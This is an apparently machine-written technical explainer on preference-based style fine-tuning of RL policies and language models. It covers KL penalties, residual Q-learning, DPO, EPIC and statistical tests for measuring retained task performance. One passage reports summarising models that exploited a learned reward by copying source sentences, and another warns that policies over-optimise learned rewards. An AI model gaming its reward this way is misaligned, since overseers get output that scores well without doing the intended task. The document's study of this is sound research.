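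Training runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the original model. The team therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when below, by at most 2% at a time. The target was 10 nats for happy text and 6 for descriptive text. Each continuation was 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 10 nats is about 0.4 per token.

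After training on 5,000 human choices, the model beat the original on 88% of test passages for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness, by majority vote of three raters. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. These results are good evidence that the style changed, but they don't measure how much of the original's writing ability the model kept, because the raters didn't score coherence separately.

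In another test, a program judged how positive the text was, which made it possible to estimate the highest reward achievable at each distance from the original model. After 2 million continuations, as many as in the main experiments, a smaller model was still well short of that reward. Longer training closed most of the gap. A policy can therefore move away from the original model without gaining as much style as that distance allows, and more training may help more than a weaker penalty.

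The penalty also can't prevent unwanted behaviour that the original model already shows. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarising models on 60,000 human choices, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. On news articles, 98% of their sentences were copies. The original model had sometimes copied too, so the penalty for copying was small, and the learned reward made copying much more common. For 84% of the news articles, raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. Only one of 30 news summaries made a claim that the article didn't support.

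### Robots that learned by imitation

*FDPP* applies the same idea to robots that have no task reward because they learned from human demonstrations. Each robot starts with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions through many small corrections. For each preference, a person compares 1,024 pairs of single moments from the robot's runs, and a reward model learns from the answers. Fine-tuning then uses only this reward and a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two diffusion policies is hard to calculate, so the method penalises an upper bound on it, the sum of the divergences over all the corrections.

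In the simulated Push-T task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The new preference was to keep the pusher out of an area at the bottom right. In a second task, a robot arm stacks one block on another, and the preferences were to place the upper block closer to the centre of the lower one or to line up their sides.

| Preference | Measure of the preference | Success rate | Average length of a run |
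|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an area | Runs that avoid it: 0% before, 100% after | 98% before, 90% after | 58 steps before, 120 after |
| Centre the blocks | Final distance: 3.91 cm before, 0.94 cm after | 88% before, 92% after | 122 steps before, 131 after |
| Line up the blocks | Final angle: 33° before, 21° after | 88% before, 96% after | 122 steps before, 118 after |

The figures for the avoided area only make sense as the share of runs that stayed out of it. The paper describes them as the share that entered it, which would mean fine-tuning made the robot do what the person disliked.

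*FDPP* attributes the longer Push-T runs to the detour around the forbidden area. The detour probably does require some extra time, but the experiment includes no robot trained on both the task and the preference, so it doesn't show whether the runs have to take twice as long. The changes in success rate are less certain. All the rates are even percentages, which would fit 50 test runs each. In that case, the Push-T robot failed in only four more runs than before, and the arm that centred the blocks succeeded in two more.

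In Push-T, the robot hardly changed its behaviour when the penalty weight was high. Lowering the weight made it follow the preference more closely, but its success rate fell sharply because the reward model did not account for moving the block to the target. For stacking, the effect of the weight was less regular. A well-centred block is less likely to fall, so following the preference also helps the robot complete the task, and moving away from the old policy is less risky.

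These preferences concern positions, distances and angles, which an engineer could have written as formulas. The results are therefore better evidence about protecting a task than about learning a style that people can't describe. They also suggest that an engineer without the task reward can choose the penalty weight by comparing how many runs succeed at each of several weights. An engineer who can't score every action can usually still tell whether a run succeeded. *FDPP*, for example, counts a Push-T run as a success if the block covers 90% of the target.

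### Recovering the task reward from the old policy

Besides keeping the new policy close to the old one, the old policy's probabilities can, under one assumption, provide all the information about the task reward that fine-tuning needs. Li and colleagues used this in residual Q-learning, published in 2023, and *MEReQ* and several other methods build on it.

The assumption is that the old policy is optimal for the task reward plus an entropy bonus of size α. The probability of action a in state s is then

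$$\pi_0(a\mid s)=e^{\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}$$

Q(s,a) is the future return, with the bonus included, that the agent can expect after taking action a. V(s) is the value of being in state s before the agent has chosen. Better actions are more likely, and actions that are equally good are equally likely. Taking logarithms, and writing Q as the immediate task reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, gives

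$$\alpha\log\pi_0(a\mid s)=r_{\text{task}}(s,a)+\gamma\,V(s')-V(s)$$

(averaged over the possible next states). The last two terms are a shaping reward of the kind Ng and colleagues studied, with V as the potential. Adding such a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the engineer can use α log π₀ in place of the unknown task reward and add the style reward to it.

This also gives the KL penalty a second meaning. At each step, the penalised reward is

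$$r_{\text{style}}+\beta\log\pi_0(a\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The middle term stands in for the task reward, and the last is an entropy bonus for the new policy. If β equals α, training maximises the unweighted sum of the task and style rewards. Otherwise, the task reward has a weight of β/α.

In the delivery robot example, the task return after fine-tuning depends heavily on whether the old policy meets this assumption. The robot's old policy was not optimal in this sense, because it chose A eleven times as often as B although both have a return of 100. An optimal policy with α = 2 would choose A and B on 47% of runs each, C on 6%, and D about once in a billion runs. Fine-tuning that policy with β = 0.1 would produce C on 72% of runs and B on nearly all the rest, for a task return of 97.1 and a style score of 0.71. Fine-tuning the robot's original policy with the same β reduced its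 task return to 73.6.

Real policies can break the assumption. Training may have stopped too early, or the policy may have learned from people whose most common actions were not their best. Engineers also often give a robot's policy the same amount of noise in every situation. *Residual Policy Gradient* does this in its experiments to make training more stable. With constant noise, the log-probability measures only how far an action is from the usual one. A 5-centimetre change of foothold gets the same log-probability on a flat floor as at the top of a staircase, although the risk to the task is very different.

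### Separate weights for the task and for randomness

Because the assumption rarely holds exactly, *Residual Policy Gradient* weights the two terms of the penalty separately, with ω′ on log π₀ to protect the task and another weight on the entropy bonus. The experiments give a new request to each of three simulated robots trained to move forward. The cheetah has to bend one hind leg less, the one-legged hopper has to jump higher, and the four-legged ant has to move sideways as well. Each cell below lists the task return first and the return on the new request second.

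| Robot | Original policy | KL penalty | Separate weights | Trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 5,896 / −540 | 5,776 / −358 | 5,845 / −356 | 6,011 / −455 |
| Hopper | 3,689 / 1,444 | 2,400 / 1,464 | 2,952 / 1,449 | 3,669 / 1,474 |
| Ant | 4,581 / 294 | 369 / 3,651 | 1,341 / 4,227 | 3,543 / 2,642 |

The cheetah kept nearly all its task return with either method. The hopper lost more than 700 points of task return with either method and gained almost no reward for height, so its total reward was lower than before fine-tuning. A hopper trained on both rewards earned slightly more for height than either fine-tuned one and lost only 20 points of task return, so nearly all of the loss was avoidable.

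The ant kept more of its task return and moved sideways faster with separate weights, so part of the loss with the KL penalty was avoidable. But the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, while the other method put a weight of 0.01 on the old policy's log-probabilities. In theory, the KL weight should equal the entropy bonus from the original training, which was 0.0001. The experiment didn't test a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which might have protected the task just as well, so it is stronger evidence against trusting the theoretical weight than for separating the two terms. Each result is also the best of five training runs, and an engineer who can't measure the task reward would find it harder to identify the best run.

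### Adjusting a racing driver without retraining it

Wang and colleagues used the log-probabilities of Gran Turismo Sophy to change how it raced. Sophy often cut across the grass, where it could keep the car stable in the simulator, and the researchers wanted it to stay on the track. Their method, Residual-MPPI, plans while the car is driving:

1. It predicts the next several actions that Sophy would take and makes many noisy variants of that sequence.
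2. A learned model of the car predicts where each variant would lead.
3. Each variant gets a score, which adds the reward for staying on the track to a weighted log-probability of the actions under Sophy's policy.
4. The planner averages the variants, with more weight on those with higher scores, and the car carries out the result.

Sophy's network never changes, so it can't forget anything, and switching off the planner brings back the original driver.

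| Driver | Average lap time (seconds) | Steps off the track |
|---|---|---|
| Sophy | 117.77 | 93.13 |
| Sophy with the planner | 123.34 | 9.03 |
| Sophy with the planner, after improving the model of the car | 122.93 | 4.43 |
| Policy retrained by residual Q-learning for 80,000 laps | 130.00 | 0.87 |

The planner needed data from about 2,000 laps to learn how the car moves, and about 100 more for the improved version. With the same 2,000 laps, the retrained policy could not yet finish a lap. The improved planner removed 95% of the off-track steps but made each lap about 5 seconds slower, which is a lot at this level of racing. Some of that slowdown was probably unavoidable, because the route over the grass was faster, but the results don't show how fast Sophy could drive while staying on the track.

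When Wang and colleagues removed the log-probabilities from the score, the car could not finish a lap. It also failed when they replaced them with direct rewards for racing. The planner looks only a short way ahead, but the log-probabilities reflect the value of the state each action leads to. They therefore contain information about what happens after the plan ends, which can make them more useful than the reward for a planner like this one.

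### When people step in

The racing experiment had a written reward for staying on the track. *MEReQ* instead infers the missing reward from the moments when a person takes over from the agent. In one simulated test, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal. The original policy pushed at any height, while the expert, which was another program, preferred to push near the base, where the bottle is less likely to tip over. Policies trained with *MEReQ* scored −140.5 on the expert's own reward, compared with −115.9 for the expert. A method that started from the same policy but inferred the expert's entire reward scored −214.1, so learning only the missing part helped. *MEReQ* also did better in tests with a human expert, including one on a real arm, but each method had only three runs.

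An emergency stop contains even less information, because it marks an action as unacceptable without providing a better one. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated spacecraft with a reward of −1 whenever a simulated supervisor stopped it for descending too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. An agent that was also penalised for KL divergence from its original policy learned to land.

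The penalty weight needed little tuning, and values spanning a factor of 10 to 100 worked nearly equally well. But the results depended on what the old policy had learned. In another test, Pronovost and colleagues started with a policy trained only on the stops. It landed in nearly half its attempts, and fine-tuning barely changed this, because its probabilities held no information about landing beyond what the stops already gave. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, and the task was to land successfully, not in a particular style.

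### Learning from stored comparisons

All the training methods so far let the new policy act while it learns, or at least simulate its actions. An engineer without a simulator can instead tune the policy offline, using only comparisons collected earlier. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to do this with language models, rearranges the solution of the KL-penalised problem:

$$S(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

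The second term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when a person compares two answers. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]}}$$

Training adjusts π until these probabilities match people's choices, with no separate reward model. For a robot, the cancellation is less complete because two clips can end in states with different prospects for future reward, and that difference stays in the formula unless the engineer accounts for it.

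The formula contains only the behaviour that people compared, which is a more serious problem for the task. If the delivery robot's comparisons all involve A and B, the data determine how much more common B should become relative to A, but they don't limit D. A network that shares its weights across behaviours could make D more common as a side effect. If the robot instead acts during training, the KL penalty applies to whatever it does, so a rise in D increases the penalty. *PREFINE* (2026) is an example of offline tuning, but it teaches a preference for safety, so it is only indirect evidence about style.

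Raters don't always need to judge the new behaviour a policy produces during training. Ziegler and colleagues compared models trained on judgements of only the original model's text with models trained while raters kept judging new text. For the two writing styles, raters liked the results about equally. For summaries, they preferred the models trained with new judgements on about 65% of articles and posts, though the researchers warn that differences between runs could explain some of this. A simple style may therefore need only one round of judgements, provided the policy stays close enough to the original for the reward model to remain accurate.

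Letting the agent act while it learns may itself reduce forgetting. *RL's Razor* found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, predicts how much earlier ability the fine-tuned model loses. Many different policies can solve the new task, and reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to find one close to the original, while training on fixed examples can end much further away. This supports using the divergence as a warning sign when there is no task reward to measure. But the link is only a general tendency, since the delivery robot could move entirely from A to B, a divergence of 2.5 nats, and lose nothing. A low divergence can also mislead if the policy has changed mainly in situations that the new training never reached.

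## Measuring the loss against the reward-optimal baseline

To measure how much task performance a policy has lost, an engineer has to run the old and new policies on the same task and compare the results, because KL divergence only measures how far the policy has moved. The engineer should choose the baseline, the test situations, the number of episodes and the largest acceptable loss before fine-tuning starts, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whatever makes the new policy look best.

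### What to fix before training

1. Save a copy of the baseline and never train that copy. Record how it chooses actions in tests, including any random noise.
2. Save the program that computes the task reward, together with the time limit for an episode.
3. Choose the test situations, including rare ones such as stairs, and keep them out of training.
4. Write down the largest acceptable loss, called the margin.

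The time limit can affect how large the loss looks. The guide *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to get out of a valley and loses 1 point per step. A car that never gets out loses 200 points with a limit of 200 steps and 10,000 points with a limit of 10,000. In the guide's tests of one algorithm with several limits, the short ones made its average look better and its results look more consistent. A short limit can hide a loss from style fine-tuning in the same way if the new policy sometimes gets stuck.

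The margin should be based on how large a loss users would notice or mind. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 percentage points for its accuracy comparisons and recommends a smaller margin for anyone to whom a wrong action would be very harmful. In *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026), one comparison between ways of training text classifiers passed with a margin of 0.010 and narrowly failed with 0.005, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing the data could have got either result.

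If the engineer trained with a task threshold, the margin is the baseline's return minus that threshold. The engineer still needs to test the policy separately after training.

### Which baseline to compare with

Suppose that a fine-tuned robot has a task return of 930. The engineer can compare it with three other policies, here with invented returns:

| Compared with | Return | Loss | What the loss includes |
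|---|---|---|---|
| The frozen baseline | 1,000 | 70 | What users lose when the new policy replaces the old one |
| The baseline after equally long extra training on the task alone | 1,020 | 90 | Also the improvement that the same training could have brought |
| The true optimum | 1,040 | 110 | Also whatever task training has not yet found |

The frozen baseline is the right comparison for deciding whether to ship the new policy, while the baseline with extra task training helps explain the loss. If the extra training had lowered the baseline's return to 960 instead of raising it to 1,020, then 40 of the 70 lost points would probably have come from further training rather than from the style, perhaps because the learning rate was too high.

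This comparison is fair only if both policies get the same number of training steps and are tuned equally carefully. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a standard algorithm that did badly at landing a simulated spacecraft with settings tuned for a different problem, and much better after retuning. An engineer who tries twenty settings for style fine-tuning and only one for extra task training will probably underestimate how much the style reduced task performance.

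A program can compute the true optimum by working backwards from the goal, but only for small problems, such as a grid of a few thousand squares. For larger ones, engineers sometimes use an "oracle", a reference policy with information that the agent doesn't have. An oracle given the position of every obstacle may do better than any policy that relies on a camera, so training may not be able to close the gap between the agent and the oracle.

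If the engineer can no longer compute the task reward, they can't do extra task training or find the true optimum. They can still run the frozen baseline and count its successes, as *FDPP* did for its robots.

### How to express the loss

A raw difference of 70 points means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. Dividing 930 by 1,000 gives 93%, but like a threshold stated as a fraction, this figure changes if someone adds a constant to every return. The remedy is again to measure from a reference policy. With a policy that acts at random as the reference, the retention is

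$$\text{retention}=\frac{J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{baseline}}-J_{\text{random}}}=\frac{930-200}{1000-200}=91.25\%$$

Here the random policy scores 200, so the baseline gained 800 points through training, and the new policy keeps 730 of them. Atari researchers rescale scores in much the same way, usually giving a random agent 0 and an average human 1 (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*).

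Retention depends on the reference policy. Suppose a robot scores 800 by standing still, 1,000 with the baseline policy and 930 with the new policy. The new policy then keeps only 130 of the 200 points that come from walking, or 65%. The engineer should use the best-scoring trivial policy as the reference and report the raw returns as well. Retention is unreliable when the baseline scores barely higher than the reference, because small errors in the measured returns then change it a great deal.

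Success rates and completion times are easier to interpret, but an average time over successful episodes can mislead. Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds from each of 90 easy starting positions and 40 seconds from each of 10 hard ones, for an average of 13. The new policy takes 12 seconds from each easy position and fails from all the hard ones. Its average is 12 seconds, so it seems faster, although it is slower from every position where it succeeds. The engineer should compare times only where both policies succeed (10 seconds against 12) and report the failures separately.

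An average over situations can also hide a large loss in one of them. Suppose 90% of the test episodes are on flat ground, where both policies succeed 99% of the time, and the other 10% are on stairs, where the success rate falls from 90% to 50%. The overall rate falls only 4 percentage points, from 98.1% to 94.1%. The test therefore needs a margin for each important situation as well as for the average. It should also report the mean return over the worst 5% of episodes, in case the failures come from a situation nobody listed.

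### Repeated runs

The measured loss varies by chance between episodes, which have different starting positions and random disturbances, and between training runs, which use random numbers generated from different seeds. An engineer needs many episodes to judge whether one policy is good enough, but needs many training runs to judge whether a fine-tuning method usually preserves task performance. Extra episodes from a single run can't replace those additional runs.

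A handful of runs can easily give a false result. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) compared two sets of five training runs from the same algorithm and found a statistically significant difference between them, with a p-value of 0.031 and a 95% interval from 259 to 1,564 points.

Pairing removes some of this noise. In the invented example below, both policies start from the same five positions.

| Starting position | Baseline | Fine-tuned policy | Loss |
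|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 915 | 65 |
| 2 | 1,040 | 965 | 75 |
| 3 | 900 | 835 | 65 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 1,025 | 75 |
| 5 | 980 | 910 | 70 |
| Average | 1,000 | 930 | 70 |

Some positions are much harder than others, but the loss is about the same in all of them. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the five differences runs from 64 to 76. If the engineer treats the columns as unrelated samples, the interval runs from −36 to 176, which includes zero, so the data no longer establish that there was any loss.

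Using the same seed for both policies doesn't always pair them. If one network uses more random numbers during setup than the other, the simulator starts at a different point in the random sequence and puts the two robots in different places. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends separate seeds for the agent and the environment. Starting the style fine-tuning and the extra task training from the same saved baseline can pair the training runs as well.

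The standard interval assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, but the bootstrap doesn't. If there are 30 differences, for example, a program draws one at random 30 times, putting it back each time, and averages the draws. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. If the test covers several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend drawing separately within each task, so that every set of draws has the same mix of tasks.

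Researchers disagree about how many runs this takes. Agarwal and colleagues found that the bootstrap worked well with 10 runs on each of 26 Atari games, but that its intervals were too narrow with 3. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, finds that such intervals often miss the true value and calls for at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment. The disagreement arises partly because 10 runs on each of 26 games give 260 results to resample, while 10 runs on one robot task give only 10.

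The number of runs needed also depends on how often training fails. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that did very badly in about 5% of runs. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure, which makes the average look too high and the results too consistent. For that algorithm, about 30 runs gave an accurate average. An engineer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure needs 59 runs, which may be practical for a small simulated robot but not for a large language model. A team that can do only three runs should publish all three results and limit its claim to the policies it tested.

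### Averages that leave out failures

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is useful for comparing algorithms across many games because it gives narrower confidence intervals than the median and is less sensitive to the few very high scores that can dominate an ordinary mean.

The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of scores, so it can exclude the policies that fine-tuning damaged most. If 16 of 20 fine-tuned policies score 1,000 and the other four collapse to zero, the ordinary mean is 800 but the interquartile mean is 1,000, because all four collapsed policies fall in the bottom quarter.

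Reporting a standard deviation can also hide a group of failures. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks with two common algorithms, PPO and SAC. In one pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, but the failed runs fell more than one standard deviation from the mean, outside the range that the standard deviation describes. Only about a third of the sets of results across the study were compatible with a bell curve.

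Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, divided by the range of possible scores. If these percentiles are 100 and 900 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the variation is 80%. A confidence interval for the mean can't replace this figure, because the interval shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if a third of them fail. With only ten runs, percentile estimates are rough, so a plot of every result is more informative.

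The engineer must also choose which saved policy represents each run. Some researchers report the highest score from any point in training, while others average the last episodes. On Atari, Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice could change the results by more than the real difference between two algorithms. Reporting the highest score favors lucky measurements. To keep the best of several saved policies, the engineer should select it using one set of episodes and measure its loss on a fresh set.

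### Testing whether the loss is acceptable

An ordinary significance test assumes that two policies are equally good and looks for evidence against this, so with too little data, a loss often looks insignificant. *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains that a non-inferiority test instead assumes the new policy is worse by more than the margin, and the data must rule this out. A policy therefore fails this test when there is too little data.

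Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. The baseline succeeds in 98% of 200 episodes, and the fine-tuned policy succeeds in 90% of another 200. The measured loss is 8 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98\times0.02}{200}+\frac{0.90\times0.10}{200}}=0.0234$$

or 2.34 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 8, from 3.4 to 12.6. All of it is above zero, so the loss is real. The policy passes only if the whole interval is below 5, and since the upper end is 12.6, it fails. The loss could still be within the margin, because the interval also includes values between 3.4 and 5, but the test has not ruled out a much larger one.

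With the same success rates over only 50 episodes each, the interval runs from −1.2 to 17.2. Because it includes zero, a paper could report "no significant loss" even though the policy may have lost 17 points. Agarwal and colleagues warn more generally that a non-significant result doesn't show there is no effect. The policy still fails the non-inferiority test.

| Success rates | Episodes for each policy | 95% interval for the loss, in points | Has the test established a loss? | Does the policy pass with a 5-point margin? |
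|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 90% | 50 | −1.2 to 17.2 | No | No |
| 98% and 90% | 200 | 3.4 to 12.6 | Yes | No |
| 98% and 97% | 1,000 | −0.4 to 2.4 | No | Yes |
| 98% and 96% | 2,000 | 0.9 to 3.1 | Yes | Yes |

The loss in the last row is real, but small enough that an engineer who had agreed to a 5-point margin can ship the policy. The same engineer would have to reject it under a promise of no loss at all.

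The formula gives only a rough approximation when failures are rare. A baseline that succeeds in 98% of 50 episodes has failed just once, so an exact method would be safer. With a 95% interval, a policy whose true loss is exactly 5 points has about a 2.5% chance of passing.

The necessary number of episodes depends on how close the true loss is to the margin. For a baseline that succeeds 98% of the time, these numbers give a 90% chance of passing with a 5-point margin:

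| True loss | Episodes for each policy |
|---|---|
| None | About 165 |
| 2 points | About 680 |
| 4 points | About 8,000 |

This is another reason to decide the margin in advance. A real robot can't run 8,000 episodes overnight as a simulator can, so a team testing on hardware may have to accept a wider margin or a less certain answer. Marta and colleagues ran each method 20 times with Spot, which was enough to show that plain fine-tuning failed, but far too few runs to establish that two methods are within 5 points of each other.

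Running both policies from the same starting positions helps here too. Suppose that in 200 paired episodes, both policies succeed in 178, both fail in 2, only the baseline succeeds in 18 and only the new policy succeeds in 2. The success rates are again 98% and 90%, but the interval for the loss narrows slightly, to between 3.8 and 12.2 percentage points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* compares such paired results with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the 20 episodes where the outcomes differ. If the policies were equally good, each would succeed in about half of these, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would happen by chance about four times in 10,000. The test only checks whether the policies differ, so the engineer still needs the interval to compare the loss with the margin.

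For returns rather than success rates, *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) uses a paired test of relative loss that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Because it tests the median, up to half of the runs could collapse without affecting the result much. Relative loss also makes little sense when returns are negative or close to zero.

### When a test counts the same evidence twice

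All these calculations assume that the episodes are independent, but episodes from one training run share any faults of that run. If an engineer fine-tunes 10 policies and tests each for 100 episodes, the 1,000 results contain much less information about the method than 1,000 separately trained policies would. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for such grouped data that also accounts for both models facing the same cases. A simpler solution is to resample whole runs in the bootstrap.

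*Stateful CARS* (2026) had little data left after this correction. It compared two versions of a language-model agent on 15 tasks, with a non-inferiority margin of 0.10 in average reward. Six variants of the experiment repeated the same tasks, so the 90 paired runs formed only 15 independent groups. Four of the six variants failed the non-inferiority test because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants with the same model and configuration gave opposite results, a loss of 0.133 and a gain of 0.133. The paper concludes that the question is unresolved and that answering it would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

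Pooling many small experiments can provide enough data to test a method's average performance, but not its performance in each setting. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* had only five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, too few to test each one separately, so it pooled 90 results. A method could pass this pooled test by being good enough on average and still fail on one dataset. A robot could again pass despite performing much worse on stairs.

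Testing many policies creates the opposite risk, that one may pass by luck. If an engineer tests 20 saved policies that all lose exactly 5 points, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. A fresh test of the chosen policy solves this. Requiring one policy to pass in every situation doesn't create this risk, since a policy that is really too bad on stairs still has to pass the stairs test.

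### Testing the style

A policy that keeps all of its task performance but gains none of the wanted style has also failed. A high learned reward doesn't prove that the policy has the style, because training may have over-optimised that reward. People therefore have to compare the new policy's behaviour with the old one's without knowing which is which.

As with the training comparisons, the two clips should have similar task results, so the fairest comparisons come from paired episodes in which both policies succeeded. In the example above, this leaves 178 pairs. Each pair should show the same part of the task at the same playback speed, with the new policy on the left in a random half of the pairs. Some raters should be people who didn't label the training data, since the policy may have learned the labellers' taste. A few pairs should show the baseline twice, to check whether raters favour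 one side of the screen.

If raters prefer the new policy in 125 of the 178 pairs, it wins 70% of the time, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 77%. This interval is too narrow if a few people made all the judgements, because each person's taste affects many pairs. Resampling whole raters accounts for that. The engineer should also report the 22 pairs left out, 18 of which are missing because only the new policy failed. A robot may move worst just before it fails, so comparing only successful episodes may make its style look better than it is.

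Raters should also compare the new policy with the longer-trained baseline, because extra task training can change style. If they prefer the new policy to the frozen baseline in 70% of pairs but to the longer-trained baseline in only 55%, most of the apparent improvement came from the extra task training.

Many robotics papers measure style automatically instead. Wen and colleagues compared the robot's movement with the recordings using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of two movements to line them up before measuring the distance between them. They converted this distance into a score between 0 and 1. It is easy to compute and repeatable, but it measures resemblance to the recordings, so a gait that people like better than the recorded one would score lower than an exact copy.

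An engineer can't judge from a single policy whether a method offers a good trade-off. Suppose method A loses 20 points of task return and wins 60% of the style comparisons, while method B loses 50 and wins 75%. Either could be better. If raising A's style weight brings it to 75% with a loss of only 35 points, A is better at that degree of style. The engineer should train each method at several style weights and plot style against task return, with an interval around every point. She should then compare the methods at equal style rather than at equal weight, because their weights may be on different scales.

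Marta and colleagues tried this with their cheetah robot, setting the strength of the learned correction to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Higher settings gave more style and less task return.

### Finding where the loss came from

The measured loss combines the necessary cost of the style with avoidable losses from the learned reward and from the fine-tuning. To separate them, an engineer can run a trial with a style that does have a formula, such as keeping the robot's head high. A program uses the formula to answer comparisons, with some deliberate errors, and the reward model learns from those answers. The engineer then trains policies in several ways and adjusts the weights until all the styled ones have the same score on the true formula. Here is an invented result:

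| Policy | Task return |
|---|---|
| Baseline, without the style | 1,000 |
| Trained on the task reward and the style formula from the start | 960 |
| Baseline fine-tuned with the style formula | 945 |
| Baseline fine-tuned with the learned style reward | 930 |

The total loss is 70 points. The policy trained on both rewards from the start has the same style and loses only 40, so at least 30 points were avoidable. Replacing the learned reward with the formula recovers 15 of these, so they are due to the reward model. The remaining 15 come from the fine-tuning, perhaps through forgetting. More comparisons might recover the points lost to the reward model but would not recover those lost to fine-tuning.

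The 40-point loss against this baseline is only an upper limit on the loss that the style requires, so the engineer should compare the agent with the best policy that any method has found at that degree of style. In the hopper experiment of *Residual Policy Gradient*, this comparison alone showed that nearly all of the loss was avoidable.

Marta and colleagues had formulas for their style rewards: the height of the cheetah's head, the height of the walking robots' bodies, and a penalty when a robot arm moved into the left side of its workspace. But all four methods in their results learned from comparisons. Training a robot directly on the formulas would have shown how much each learned reward reduced task return.

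A real style has no formula that could replace the reward model, but the engineer can still double the number of comparisons, retrain, and adjust the weight until the new policy matches the old one in blind style tests. If the loss in task performance shrinks, the reward model was probably responsible for part of it. If it doesn't, the engineer should look at the fine-tuning or ask people to accept a little less of the style.

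### Comparing reward functions directly

Training and testing a policy for every version of a reward model takes a lot of computation. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two reward functions without training any policy.

EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping, the kind of extra reward that doesn't change which policy is best. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes this step as

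$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma\,r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma\,r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S and S′ are randomly chosen states and A is a random action. For a pure shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the added terms cancel the original ones exactly and the result is zero, provided S and S′ come from the same distribution. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards over many random transitions, and converts it into a distance:

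$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Identical rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones 0.71, and exact opposites 1. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

Marta and colleagues used EPIC to measure how far each method had moved the drawer-closing robot's reward model from the original. In the table below, co-training means fine-tuning the model on the old and new comparisons together, and the task returns are for 200 style comparisons.

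| Method | EPIC distance | Correlation with the original reward | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 0.216 | 0.91 | 3,576 |
| SURF | 0.257 | 0.87 | 3,506 |
| Co-training | 0.311 | 0.81 | 2,432 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.327 | 0.79 | 2,971 |

FLoRA had the smallest EPIC distance from the original reward and the highest task return. Co-training had a smaller distance than plain fine-tuning but a lower return. The returns varied so much between runs that this reversal could be due to chance, though it fits the other reasons why EPIC can't replace testing the policy.

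A policy trained on a learned reward can behave badly even when the EPIC distance to the true reward is small, because EPIC averages over many transitions while training pushes the policy toward the few with the highest reward. Suppose two rewards agree on all but one of 10,000 sampled transitions, and on that one the learned reward is too high by ten standard deviations. The correlation is still about 0.995, and the EPIC distance is only about 0.05. But if the robot can repeat that transition, training on the learned reward may lead it to do only that.

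EPIC's random transitions also include many impossible ones, such as a drawer going from open to closed in a single step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the method therefore evaluates learned rewards on inputs unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. For this reason alone, two models that agree everywhere the robot can go might have a large EPIC distance.

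Learning a style should move the reward some distance from the original, and a reward model that learned nothing from the new comparisons would have a distance of zero. In a trial where the task and style rewards have known formulas, it makes more sense to measure the distance to their true combination. Even then, EPIC ignores the scale of a separate style reward, which matters when that reward is added to the task reward. Comparing rewards also cannot show whether the policy has lost an ability, such as climbing stairs.

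*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform. It recommends using EPIC in addition to testing the policy. An engineer with ten candidate reward models could use EPIC to decide which two or three to train on first.
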